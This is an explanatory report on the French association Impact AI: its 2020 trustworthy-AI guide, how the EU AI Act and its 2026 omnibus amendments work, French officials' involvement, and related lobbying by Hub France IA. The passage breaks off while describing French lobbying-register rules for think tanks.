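# Impact AI's engagement with the EU AI Act and French AI policy

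## Impact AI and the European rules on AI

Impact AI is a French association, founded in 2018, that promotes the responsible use of artificial intelligence. Its members are companies, consultancies, schools and research bodies. It describes itself as a "think and do tank", a group that produces practical tools as well as ideas. It has engaged with European regulation through a 2020 guide for companies, a vice-president's remarks at a 2021 seminar on the EU's proposed AI law, and a 2022 event on that law with French officials.

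The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules for AI systems according to the risk they pose. It applies directly in France, as in every other member state. France also has a national AI strategy with its own budget and officials, and Impact AI has dealt with some of the people who run it.

### Aims, members and leadership

Impact AI has two stated aims, neither of which mentions regulation: to address the ethical and societal issues that AI raises, and to support innovative projects that benefit society. Motherbase's directory entry *Think & Do Tank #AI #ethics #France* reproduces the association's own wording, and ActuIA, a French AI news outlet, gave nearly the same aims in December 2020.

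Much of the association's activity has had little to do with law. The polling firm IFOP surveyed French people for it in November 2019 and found that a third still did not trust AI. From 25 May to 5 June 2020, the association held explor'ia, an online programme of conferences, workshops and courses. ActuIA's *Impact AI*, an index of the outlet's coverage, also includes a 2022 toolbox for companies that want a "green AI approach". The toolbox's main contributors were Axionable, DC Brain, Intel, Microsoft and Orange, all members of the association's environment taskforce.

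The sixteen organisations that contributed to the 2020 guide give the best view of the membership. Some are large users of AI, such as the insurers AXA, MAIF and Macif and the rail network operator SNCF Réseau. Microsoft and Thales sell AI systems or products that contain them. Deloitte France, PwC France and Axionable advise other companies on AI. The list also includes a business school (Grenoble École de Management), a public research body (the CEA) and the professional institute of French actuaries. No trade union or consumer group appears on it.

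An Eventbrite profile under the name Impact AI gives the membership as more than 80 organisations, including large corporations, consultancies, start-ups, associations and academic institutions. The profile probably belongs to the French association, though it does not mention France. It is undated, but was online in June 2026 with no events planned.

In December 2022 Impact AI's president was Christophe Liénard, central innovation director of the Bouygues group, and Gwendal Bihan, chief executive of Axionable, was a vice-president. Both names come from the programme in ActuIA's *Visionnez l’AI Act Day co-organisé par datacraft et Impact AI*. Because both men also held senior company posts, their public statements may reflect their employers' experience as much as an agreed position of the association. The latest information on its leadership, from November 2024 or earlier, is in La villa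 numeris' French policy paper *Pour une IA à impact positif*, which names Roxana Rugina as executive director.

### How the AI Act works

The AI Act regulates uses of AI more than techniques. A language model that sorts a company's archive brings almost no duties with it, while the same model brings heavy ones if the company uses it to rank job applicants. Alain Dubost, in *Calendrier de mise en œuvre du RIA*, a practical sheet for the French information-security association Clusif, divides AI systems under the Act into four levels of risk:

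- Prohibited uses are those that nobody may sell or practise in the EU, such as the social scoring of individuals. EU legislators extended the list in 2026. Since 2 December of that year it has also covered systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent.
- High-risk uses are lawful, but only if the system meets detailed requirements. They address dangers such as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack.
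- Transparency-only uses carry a duty to inform. A chatbot's users must know that they are dealing with a machine, and providers of generative systems must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text.
- Minimal-risk uses, which include most everyday business software, carry no specific requirements. Companies may sign up to voluntary codes of conduct.

An AI system can be high-risk under either Annex III or Annex I of the Act. Annex III lists sensitive areas. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment.

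A provider may exempt its system from the high-risk classification under Annex III if it concludes that the system, although it operates in a sensitive area, poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider makes this initial assessment itself. It must document the assessment before it markets the system, enter the system in an EU database, and show the assessment to national authorities if they ask.

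Duties also depend on role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally under its own authority. The provider has most of the duties for a high-risk system: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, the conformity assessment, registration and monitoring after sale. The deployer must organise human oversight, manage the data it feeds in, inform the people concerned and, in some cases, assess the system's effect on fundamental rights.

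The roles of provider and deployer overlap more than their definitions suggest. Dubost, who works at Michelin, counts a company that builds a system only for internal use as its provider. A deployer can also become a provider by substantially modifying a system it bought, for instance by changing its purpose or retraining the model. An insurer with its own data scientists may therefore be the deployer of one tool and the provider of another. Dubost advises companies to look first at their human resources processes, where the highest risks are most likely to lie.

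This division of labour gives Impact AI's members different stakes in the rules. A seller of high-risk systems pays for the documentation and testing. A buyer benefits from both because it can hardly supervise a tool without knowing its limits. It therefore has some reason to want strict duties on suppliers. Consultancies gain clients when the rules are complicated. These are inferences from the structure of the law and do not show what any member argued for, but they are a reason not to treat one member's statement as the view of all.

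Technical standards translate the Act's general requirements into engineering practice. For example, the Act requires providers to make high-risk systems accurate and robust, but it sets no test procedures or thresholds. European standardisation organisations write those details into harmonised standards. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat its system as compliant on the points the standard covers unless there is evidence against it. A provider may prove compliance in another way, but it must then work out for itself what the Act requires and defend its interpretation.

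The standards therefore matter to companies almost as much as the Act, and they have come late. Dubost suggests that companies without a model to follow consider ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. He writes that certification shows good will and provides a framework, but does not guarantee compliance with the Act.

### From guidelines to law, and the delay of 2026

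The EU began with voluntary guidelines for "trustworthy AI", its term for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, set up by the European Commission, published them in 2019. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper in which it considered mandatory requirements for high-risk applications, and on 21 April 2021 it proposed the AI Act. ITU's *AI for Good*, a report from the UN agency for digital technologies, presents the expert group's work as the start of the process that led to the Act. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its obligations due to apply in stages up to August 2027.

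On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to simplify how the Act works in practice. Parliament adopted a compromise version on 16 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Résultat de la première lecture du Parlement européen* (2026). The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the requirements for Annex III systems would have begun to apply.

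The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) sets the following dates:

| Rules | Date under the 2024 Act | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibitions; duty to promote AI literacy among staff | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, but the literacy duty is lighter |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except that generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule |
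| Prohibitions on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under the product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay is sixteen months for the sensitive uses and twelve for the products. EU legislators justified it on the grounds that standards and guidance were late, several national authorities were not in place, and keeping the original date risked a steep rise in companies' costs. They did not argue that the requirements themselves were mistaken, and most were kept.

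The omnibus changes some of the Act's requirements as well as its deadlines. Under the 2024 Act, providers and deployers had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The omnibus also largely removes machinery from the Act's direct application. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The legislators also narrowed the term "safety component", so AI used only for convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation does not generally make a product high-risk.

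The treatment of existing systems may matter as much to companies as the new dates. A high-risk system placed on the market before the requirements apply to it has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards. A recruitment tool launched in 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk requirements for years if its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

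National Law Review warns companies against treating the omnibus as a general pause, and four of the table's six rows are indeed already in effect. The AI Act's high-risk rules, however, will not require a company to keep technical documentation on its hiring software or test it for bias until December 2027. Until then, data protection and discrimination law still apply, but any further controls depend on self-governance, meaning the rules, roles and checks that a company adopts for its own AI without a legal obligation.

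### The French authorities

Impact AI has dealt repeatedly with three French public bodies or offices, including the Direction générale des entreprises (DGE) and the CNIL. The DGE is the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, and by 2022 it had an artificial intelligence unit. The CNIL is the data protection authority and has issued recommendations on developing AI systems. Its work overlaps with the AI Act because, as Dubost points out, high-risk uses generally involve personal data.

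The national coordinator for AI coordinates the national strategy across ministries and reports to the prime minister, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. Renaud Vedel held that post in December 2020, when Impact AI published its guide for companies, and he wrote its preface.

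## 2020: a guide to trustworthy AI, and what the law later required

In December 2020 Impact AI published a guide to help companies put trustworthy AI into practice. It combines about thirty case reports from members with a self-assessment for companies. The EU had no AI law at the time.

### The guide and its self-assessment

Impact AI's guide describes how companies turned existing ethical principles into everyday procedures, and Impact AI did not write new principles for it. According to ActuIA, the case reports illustrate how to design, produce and manage reliable AI systems in line with EU and OECD principles. The EU's principles come from its 2019 guidelines, which drew more than 500 comments as a draft, according to the European Commission's *Lignes directrices en matière d'éthique pour une IA digne de confiance*.

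The self-assessment sorts good practices into four themes: ethical principles, sponsorship, governance model, and protocols and tools. A company rates itself on each theme using five levels of maturity. In corporate usage, sponsorship usually means the backing of a senior executive, and a governance model sets out who decides what. Maturity scales generally rate how well established a practice is within an organisation, so a high score describes the company rather than any one of its AI systems. ActuIA's article gives the number of levels but not the criteria for each.

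Marcin Detyniecki, head of research and development and group chief data scientist at the insurer AXA, led the working group. Four of the sixteen contributors came from the insurance sector: AXA, MAIF, Macif and the Institute of Actuaries. The others included Orange, Schneider Electric, the data science non-profit Substra and the Cercle InterElles, a network for women in technology companies.

Detyniecki conceded that companies did not have all the technical answers to guarantee a flawless AI, but said French organisations were already willing to set up mechanisms for managing it responsibly.

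ActuIA's article closely follows Impact AI's own presentation. It calls the guide unique in Europe and quotes nobody from outside the association. It states that the case reports prove this type of AI is mature enough for general use. Thirty reports cannot prove that, because the contributors were describing their own work and chose which cases to include. The reports are better evidence that by 2020 some large French organisations had procedures for managing AI that they were willing to show to others.

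### The approach to the French government

When Impact AI published the guide, with its preface by Vedel, it also approached the French government to promote responsible AI. ActuIA reported that the government wanted to compare how companies implemented trustworthy AI with the theory in French and European regulations, so as to change those regulations.

That account of the government's wishes comes from an ActuIA article based on Impact AI's presentation, not from the government. The idea is plausible, because officials who know how companies already test and document their systems can write requirements that are easier to apply. The companies that supply the examples also gain a chance to shape rules that will bind them and their competitors. But ActuIA named no ministry, no meeting and no rule that Impact AI wanted changed. Its article is evidence that Impact AI had access to officials,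 but not that it influenced the law.

In 2021, Vedel presented a similar voluntary guide as preparation for the law rather than a substitute for it. He and Katya Lainé of Numeum, a trade body for French digital companies, signed the foreword to Numeum's *Guide pratique pour des IA éthiques*. The Commission had by then proposed the AI Act, and the foreword describes Numeum's initiative as a key step in preparing to comply with the principles of the future regulation.

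### Which practices became duties

The legal scholar Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators around the world have mostly responded to AI with ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, whereas the EU chose binding rules. The AI Act covers many of the same subjects as the guide's four themes, but most of its duties apply only to high-risk systems. The table matches each theme with the part of the Act closest to it in subject, but a company that follows the guide would not necessarily comply with the Act.

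| Theme in the 2020 guide | Closest part of the AI Act | Who must comply | What remains voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles | Codes of conduct (Article 95) | Nobody | Ethics charters and codes of conduct |
| Sponsorship | Accountability of management and staff (Article 17) | Providers of high-risk systems | Ethics boards; executive sponsors for other AI |
| Governance model | Quality management (Article 17); oversight and monitoring in use (Article 26) | Providers under Article 17, deployers under Article 26, for high-risk systems | Company-wide governance of other AI |
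| Protocols and tools | Technical requirements (Articles 9 to 15) | Providers of high-risk systems | The same controls on other AI |

Article 95 of the AI Act encourages companies to adopt codes of conduct, but no article obliges them to adopt a charter of ethical principles. Through a code, companies can apply some or all of the requirements for high-risk systems to their other systems. A code can also include commitments on environmental sustainability or inclusive design, for example. Individual companies may write codes, as may organisations that represent providers or deployers. The omnibus that the European Commission proposed in 2025 left the codes voluntary. Its only change to Article 95 was to add small mid-caps (companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise) to the businesses whose needs authorities must consider when they encourage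 codes.

Management accountability, by contrast, became a duty for providers of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 17*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists thirteen things that a provider's quality management system must cover. They include a compliance strategy, test procedures before, during and after development, data management, record-keeping and incident reporting. The last item is an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for the other twelve. The provider must put the system in writing.

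In April 2021 ActuIA reported that Orange, one of the guide's contributors, had created a data and AI ethics council of eleven leading figures, chaired by Stéphane Richard, then the company's chairman and chief executive. Such a council can show executive commitment and might well improve decisions, but the Act does not require one. A provider with such a council would still breach Article 17 if it had not written down who was responsible for testing a high-risk system.

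The European standard for Article 17, EN 18286, appeared only in July 2026, according to BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). VDE, the German electrical engineering association, writes that the 2025 draft called for a compliance strategy that makes top management responsible, which is close to what companies usually mean by sponsorship.

The omnibus somewhat eased the quality management requirements for smaller companies. Providers must still achieve the rigour needed for compliance, but the effort should be proportionate to their size, and the law now names small mid-caps. Small and medium-sized enterprises with no partner or linked enterprises may also simplify some elements of their quality management system, an option the Act previously reserved for microenterprises. The start-ups among Impact AI's members may benefit, but groups such as AXA or Thales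 will not.

Most of the detail is in Articles 9 to 15, the nearest equivalent of the guide's "protocols and tools". They require the provider to:

- manage risks throughout the system's life (Article 9)
- use suitable data and examine them for bias (Article 10)
- keep technical documentation (Article 11)
- make the system log events automatically (Article 12)
- give deployers clear instructions (Article 13)
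- make human oversight possible (Article 14)
- achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15)

The omnibus kept all seven requirements. Small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-caps may now use a simplified form for the technical documentation. A system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the essential requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, and its declaration of conformity covers those requirements.

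Testing for bias often requires sensitive data, for example on health or ethnic origin, that data protection law normally restricts. The 2024 Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems. They may use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, is inadequate, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The article does not require these companies to test for bias, but it removes a legal obstacle for those that choose to.

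### Self-assessment within the AI Act

The AI Act itself relies heavily on self-assessment. Before marketing a high-risk system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the requirements. For seven of the eight sensitive areas in Annex III, including employment, education and essential services, the provider carries out this assessment itself. *Article 43*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, does not involve a notified body (an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check products) in these areas. For biometrics, the eighth area, the provider may need one if it has not fully applied harmonised standards.

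Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the internal procedure in three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, then examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements of Articles 9 to 15. Finally, it checks that the system's design and development process and its post-launch monitoring plan match the documentation.

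The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) lists post-market monitoring as an ongoing requirement. VDE adds that a substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned and documented the change in advance. The Commission can also extend third-party assessment to other sensitive areas.

Unlike a company filling in Impact AI's questionnaire, a provider assessing its own system under the AI Act then signs a declaration that makes it legally responsible for the system's compliance, and keeps the documentation for ten years. An authority can demand the documentation, test the system and order it off the market. The maximum fine for most breaches by providers and deployers is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises and, since the omnibus, small mid-caps, it is whichever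 is lower.

### An invented example: pricing life insurance

Suppose a French insurer gave itself the highest score on all four themes of the 2020 guide. It then builds a model that sets premiums for individual life policies from each applicant's age, health and occupation, and starts using it in early 2028. This hypothetical example uses the rules of the Act as amended in 2026.

The model is high-risk because Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. The insurer could not use the exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, since that exemption never covers systems that profile individuals. The insurer is both provider and deployer because it built the model for its own use.

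As provider, the insurer must:

- meet the technical requirements of Articles 9 to 15, from risk management and data quality to human oversight and cybersecurity
- have a quality management system (Article 17)
- carry out the internal conformity assessment, sign the declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking and register the system in the EU database (Articles 43 and 47 to 49)
- monitor the model after launch and report serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73)

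Under Article 17(4), an insurer or other financial institution that complies with the internal governance rules of EU financial services law has already met most of the Act's quality management duty. It must still set up the risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting that the Act requires. An insurer's general governance may therefore help it meet the duty, but through compliance with insurance law rather than through its score.

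As deployer, the insurer must:

- follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people, check that the input data are relevant, monitor the model and keep its logs (Article 26)
- tell applicants that it uses the system, and explain on request the part the system played in a decision that significantly affects them (Articles 26 and 86)
- assess the model's effect on fundamental rights before using it (Article 27)

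Applicants should be told the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes, and that they have a right to an explanation, according to a recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya.

The duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment falls mainly on public bodies and on private companies that provide public services, so most private companies do not have to do one. The law firm Freshfields notes that the duty also covers any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Hogan Lovells' *Artificial intelligence in the insurance sector* (2024) predicted a high impact on insurers for that reason.

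In this example the insurer would describe how it uses the model and how often, which groups the model might harm, who oversees the model, and what happens if something goes wrong. It might find that the model makes cover unaffordable for people who recovered from a serious illness years ago, and would then need to plan a response, including a way for them to complain. The European Commission's *Article 27* explains that the insurer must send the results to the supervisory authority and update the assessment when circumstances change.

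The omnibus kept the duty but simplified the paperwork. The insurer will probably also need a data protection impact assessment, since the model uses health data. The amended Article 27 allows the insurer to refer to that assessment, or copy relevant parts of it, instead of repeating the analysis. The EU's AI Office must also supply a questionnaire template.

The insurer would have fewer duties if the facts were different. If it had bought the model from a software company and used it unaltered, it would have only the deployer's duties. If it had launched the model in mid-2027, none of the listed duties would apply until the design changed significantly. If the model priced car insurance, it would not be high-risk, because Annex III covers only life and health policies. Good practice would then depend mainly on the insurer's self-governance.

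A high score in the 2020 self-assessment would have no legal effect in any of these cases. The work behind it could still save the insurer time, because a company that already documents its tests has material for the technical file. But the score measures the organisation rather than the particular system that the conformity assessment covers, and a well-governed company can still build a model that overcharges some of its customers.

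### The value of an unchecked score

The best argument for a voluntary guide is that companies can use it before the law applies. Impact AI's appeared seven years before the requirements for Annex III systems are due to apply. A company that waited for the law would have used AI for years with no specific framework for managing it. The guide also offered practical detail that legislation cannot easily provide. For example, Article 14 requires human oversight, but a case report can describe who in a real company reviews the system's output and when.

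Voluntary guides are also easier to revise than laws. Hub France IA (2024), another French AI association, published an ethics guide in 2023, when no legislation formally governed AI development, and a second version in December 2024, after the Act had entered into force. The EU took about eight months to amend the Act.

The weakness of Impact AI's self-assessment is the apparent lack of an outside check on the results, since ActuIA mentions none. A company chooses who answers the questions and how generously to interpret them, so two companies with the same score may have quite different controls. A company may also have reason to be generous, because ActuIA lists damage to reputation among the risks of using AI badly.

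This matters little if the score stays inside the company, because a management team that wants to find its weak points gains nothing by inflating it. An honest low score may be more useful than a high one. The objection is much stronger when a company shows its score to customers, or when an association cites its members' practices to the government as evidence of what regulation should require. Impact AI's *Observatoire de la Notoriété et de l'Image de l'Intelligence Artificielle en France* (2021) reports that three quarters of French people considered trustworthy AI a priority, but an unverified score gives them little reason to trust a particular company.

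Outside verification was a familiar idea at the time. Substra, one of the guide's contributors, developed its own assessment of data science practices in 2020. Substra Foundation's *Growing applications of AI techniques vs. growing concerns* names three main inspirations, all of which involve checks by outsiders: the B Corp label for companies, the ISO 27001 standard for information security, and Don en confiance, a French scheme for charities.

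## 2021 to 2026: Impact AI in the debate on the AI Act

Six months after Impact AI published its guide for companies, one of its vice-presidents spoke at a seminar on the proposed AI Act. The seminar took place on 10 June 2021, seven weeks after the European Commission presented the text. Facebook, the French think tank Renaissance Numérique and a Grenoble Alpes University chair that studies the law of AI organised it. About forty people took part, including lawyers, engineers, officials, researchers and representatives of companies and civil society.

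The vice-president was Marcin Detyniecki of AXA, who had led the working group behind the guide. He was one of six people who gave opening remarks. The others were Salvatore Scalzo, a policy and legal officer for AI at the Commission, and one person each from a Slovenian ministry, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, the campaign group Article 19 and Norway's data protection authority. Detyniecki was the only company employee among the six, and the organisers listed him under both AXA and Impact AI. They thanked him in a footnote but did not report what he said.

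### The organisers' submission to the Commission

In August 2021 Renaissance Numérique and the Grenoble chair responded to the draft law in *Proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which Facebook did not sign. They published it that October, in the week when EU telecommunications ministers first debated the draft law, according to their announcement, *European legislation on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The submission draws on opinions from the seminar but attributes them only to "some participants" or "some speakers". It therefore represents the position of Renaissance Numérique and the chair, and does not show what Detyniecki or Impact AI wanted.

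The paper began with the definition of AI. The Commission's draft covered software that produces outputs such as predictions or decisions for goals set by humans, provided it used a technique listed in an annex. The list included machine learning, systems based on logical rules, and statistical methods. Without the list, the paper noted, a simple calculator would have met the definition. Its main concern was who could change the list. The draft gave that power to the Commission alone, although Parliament and the Council could object. The paper suggested a more open procedure in which a planned European Artificial Intelligence Board would hear all interested parties and could propose amendments.

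They also found the high-risk category unclear because it combined systems that can injure people in ordinary use with systems that threaten fundamental rights if misused. Some participants wanted a different impact assessment for each kind. The paper also criticised the proposed ban on social scoring because it applied only to public authorities and those acting for them. The Act as adopted bans the practice for everyone.

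The authors feared that governance of the AI Act would repeat the problems of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, under which national authorities had to work out how to cooperate and how much freedom each had to interpret the rules. The draft let each member state choose its own supervisors. The authors expected data protection authorities to take a leading role but warned that these bodies had received few extra resources under the GDPR and would need more money and technical staff. They also questioned the independence of the new Board, since the Commission would have chaired it, convened its meetings, prepared the agenda and approved its rules of procedure.

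The section on impact assessments discusses where an assessment should begin and end. If a bank uses a model to help decide on loans, for example, an assessor could examine only the model or the whole decision, including what the bank's employee does with the score. Some participants thought the wider approach was more prudent and better for fundamental rights. The section adds that it could be less efficient and produce a lot of irrelevant data.

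The draft's vague wording made the problem worse. It asked for an "appropriate" type and degree of transparency without defining it, and for data sets that were "free of errors and complete". The paper argued that nobody could easily guarantee error-free, complete data for systems that search for patterns in very large, unstructured data sets. A data scientist like Detyniecki might well have raised this objection, but other engineers and researchers also took part. Article 10 of the final Act requires such data only "to the best extent possible".

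The paper's last topic was the regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment in which developers can test a new system for a limited time as they work to comply with the law. The paper called sandboxes a lever for innovation that the EU had to activate.

### The AI Act Day

Impact AI's best-documented contact with French officials on the AI Act is the AI Act Day, a morning event it organised with datacraft, a company founded and run by Isabelle Hilali. ActuIA published the programme and a recording on 15 December 2022, nine days after EU governments agreed their common position on the text. The event's stated purpose was to help companies understand and apply the future regulation.

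Officials spoke for the first hour after the welcome. Renaud Vedel, by then chief of staff to the minister for digital affairs, gave the introduction. He had written the preface to the 2020 guide as national coordinator for AI. Emmanuelle Legrand, head of the DGE's AI unit, then explained the state of the text. The French Senate described her in a March 2023 report as the official in charge of negotiating the proposal.

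Bertrand Pailhès, the CNIL's director of technology and innovation, spoke about the governance of the future law. In 2021 the CNIL had publicly called for data protection authorities to supervise the Act, as Renaissance Numérique and the Grenoble chair noted in their submission. In 2023 the Senate recommended that the CNIL take on this role in France, except in special cases set out in the regulation.

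A half-hour panel on labels, certificates and standards followed. The speakers were a project manager from AFNOR, the French standards body, the co-founder of Labelia Labs, and a research engineer from the LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory. Standards mattered to the audience because they would supply the law's technical detail. A label or certificate could provide the outside check that Impact AI's self-assessment apparently lacked.

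Company representatives spoke for the rest of the morning. Marko Erman, chief scientific officer of Thales, spoke about trusted AI, and Stéphane Gentric of the biometrics company Idemia spoke about the ethical development of facial recognition. Data and AI managers from Crédit Agricole, La Banque Postale, Orange and the construction company Colas then discussed how they were preparing for the regulation.

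All six companies were large, although Impact AI also has start-up members. The programme included no trade union, consumer group or civil liberties organisation. Their absence matters most for facial recognition, one of the most disputed subjects in the draft law, because a company that sells the technology presented the subject. The 2021 seminar had been more balanced, and its opening speakers included Article 19 and the EU's fundamental rights agency.

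Gwendal Bihan of Axionable, a vice-president of Impact AI, closed the event with ten minutes of conclusions and a "starter kit" for companies. ActuIA did not describe the kit's contents. ActuIA's *Axionable*, a favourable profile of his company, presents it as a leader in responsible AI consulting that in 2021 obtained the first AI certification issued by the LNE. Bihan therefore knew the subject from practice, and he also had a commercial interest in compliance work. The LNE was on the morning's panel.

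The programme is strong evidence of access to officials, since Impact AI and datacraft brought a minister's chief of staff, France's negotiator and a senior CNIL official to the same event. It also shows that Impact AI wanted to help companies comply with the law before the text was final. No session title suggests a demand to change the text, although Parliament was still working on it and could have amended it. But titles are limited evidence, and the managers on the last panel may well have complained about particular requirements in front of any officials who had stayed.

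### Hub France IA's written demands

In August 2021 Hub France IA, an association with more than 150 members and partners, signed the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission’s regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) with six other national associations, from Germany, Austria, Bulgaria, Poland, Slovenia and Croatia. They complained that the proposal's definition of AI could cover almost any software and urged the Commission to narrow it.

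The seven associations also asked for start-ups to be free to create their own sandboxes under a code of conduct. Involving supervisory authorities would have been optional during this phase, and a start-up would have had to comply fully with the Act only once its product had found a market. This would have saved small companies money when they have the least. But it would also have removed the main safeguard of a sandbox, which is that an authority knows what the company is testing and on whom.

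Some of their demands would have made the law stricter. The associations wanted the ban on biometric identification by the police in public spaces to cover analysis of recordings as well as live footage, with no exceptions for particular crimes. They also wanted the Act's prohibitions and obligations to cover other technologies that had the same effect as AI. This is hard to reconcile with their first demand, because a clause on equivalent effects would cover some of the ordinary software that a narrow definition would exclude.

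In December 2022, EU governments adopted a common position on the AI Act, known as the "general approach". It dropped the list of techniques from the definition of AI and added autonomy. Hub France IA published its *Position paper on general approach of the proposed Artificial intelligence Act* in February 2023. It acknowledged that the new definition narrowed the law's scope but said "autonomy" was itself uncertain and needed clarification, through a standard or by the body in charge of applying the law.

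The association made several more specific criticisms:

- **General-purpose AI.** It objected to placing the high-risk requirements on developers of pre-trained models. Several parties may contribute to such a model, especially an open-source one, and they cannot foresee every use. The governments' text also presumed that a general-purpose system might serve high-risk purposes unless its provider excluded them, which Hub France IA feared would reverse the burden of proof.
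- **Insurance.** It questioned the decision to classify AI for life and health insurance as high-risk.
- **Sandboxes.** It regretted that the definition did not say that authorities could grant exceptions to the rules, or that the provider must comply with the Act after a given time. Unlike in 2021, it took the involvement of an authority for granted.

These demands are public, so they can be compared with the final Act. The Act kept the high-risk classification for insurance, against Hub France IA's position. In March 2023, the Senate had asked for a broader classification covering any system used to set insurance premiums. Hub France IA also supported the governments' proposal to apply the requirements to existing systems only after a significant change, and the final Act contains a similar rule. But governments had already agreed on that approach, so its inclusion is weak evidence of the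 association's influence.

Hub France IA also backed a survey, published on 12 December 2022, on the Act's likely effects on AI companies, especially start-ups. According to ActuIA, the survey's organisers warned of a loss of competitiveness and investment, and pointed out that Europe attracted only 6% of global private investment in AI companies, against 53% for the United States and 23% for China. This gap existed before the AI Act applied, so the figures cannot show what the Act would add to it.

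The two associations drew on some of the same corporate groups. SNCF and La Poste appear on Hub France IA's position paper, while SNCF Réseau contributed to Impact AI's 2020 guide and La Banque Postale, part of the La Poste group, spoke at the AI Act Day. A large group could argue about the law through one association and prepare for it through the other. This might help explain why Impact AI concentrated on practical advice, but two groups are weak evidence that the associations divided the work this way.

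### Impact AI's public record since 2023

Impact AI's activity is much harder to follow after the AI Act Day. As of May 2026, ActuIA's index of articles about the association ended with that event. The company database Motherbase lists later links with the CNIL, the European Parliament and two companies, all dated 20 December 2023, and with Crédit Agricole and Macif from late 2024. Its entries don't include a description of the links. A single social media post mentioning several organisations could have produced the four December 2023 entries, so they are not evidence of a meeting or a joint project.

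The Senate's March 2023 report lists others who took part in the French debate through hearings or written contributions. They include Vedel, Legrand and Pailhès, the three officials who spoke at the AI Act Day. France Digitale, which represents start-ups, is the only business association on the list. European Digital Rights and the European consumer organisation BEUC also contributed. Impact AI is not listed, but neither is Hub France IA, which was campaigning openly for changes at the time. An association's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it had no views on the law.

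There is no known submission by Impact AI on the 2020 White Paper or the 2021 proposal, and no known statement on the final Act, the 2025 AI summit in Paris or the omnibus that delayed the high-risk rules. Web searches also found no entry for it in the French or EU lobbying registers, though searching the registers directly would be more reliable. Impact AI may have stayed out of these debates, or it may have given its views in private or through its members.

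Other French organisations did comment on the omnibus. In March 2026 France Digitale called the proposal generally beneficial to start-ups and growing companies, and supported its concessions for small mid-caps. The French Senate's European affairs committee was more critical, objecting to the speed of the negotiations, which ended on 7 May 2026, less than four months after the French translation appeared. The committee warned that changing the rules in a rush and without an impact study risked letting the digital industry dictate them.

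### When a think tank counts as a lobbyist

Hub France IA has been in the EU Transparency Register since April 2018. LobbyFacts' *Hub France IA*, a page based on register data, puts the organisation's 2019 lobbying costs at €9,999. It also lists one high-level meeting with the Commission and six people whose combined lobbying work equalled one and a half full-time jobs.

France has its own register, which the Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique (HATVP) maintains. Organisations that qualify as "interest representatives", the French legal term for lobbyists, must declare who lobbies for them, what they did and how much they spent. Failing to declare this can lead to a year in prison and a €15,000 fine. Interest representatives also may not organise events at which officials' speaking slots depend on a payment.

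Whether think tanks had to register as lobbyists was unclear until the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled on the question in October 2024. From 2022 the HATVP had asked the Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, to register or report its contacts with officials. In July 2023 the HATVP published guidelines that counted a think tank as a lobbyist if it contacted officials to influence public decisions, either regularly or as its main activity. The institute challenged the guidelines and the HATVP's letters to it.

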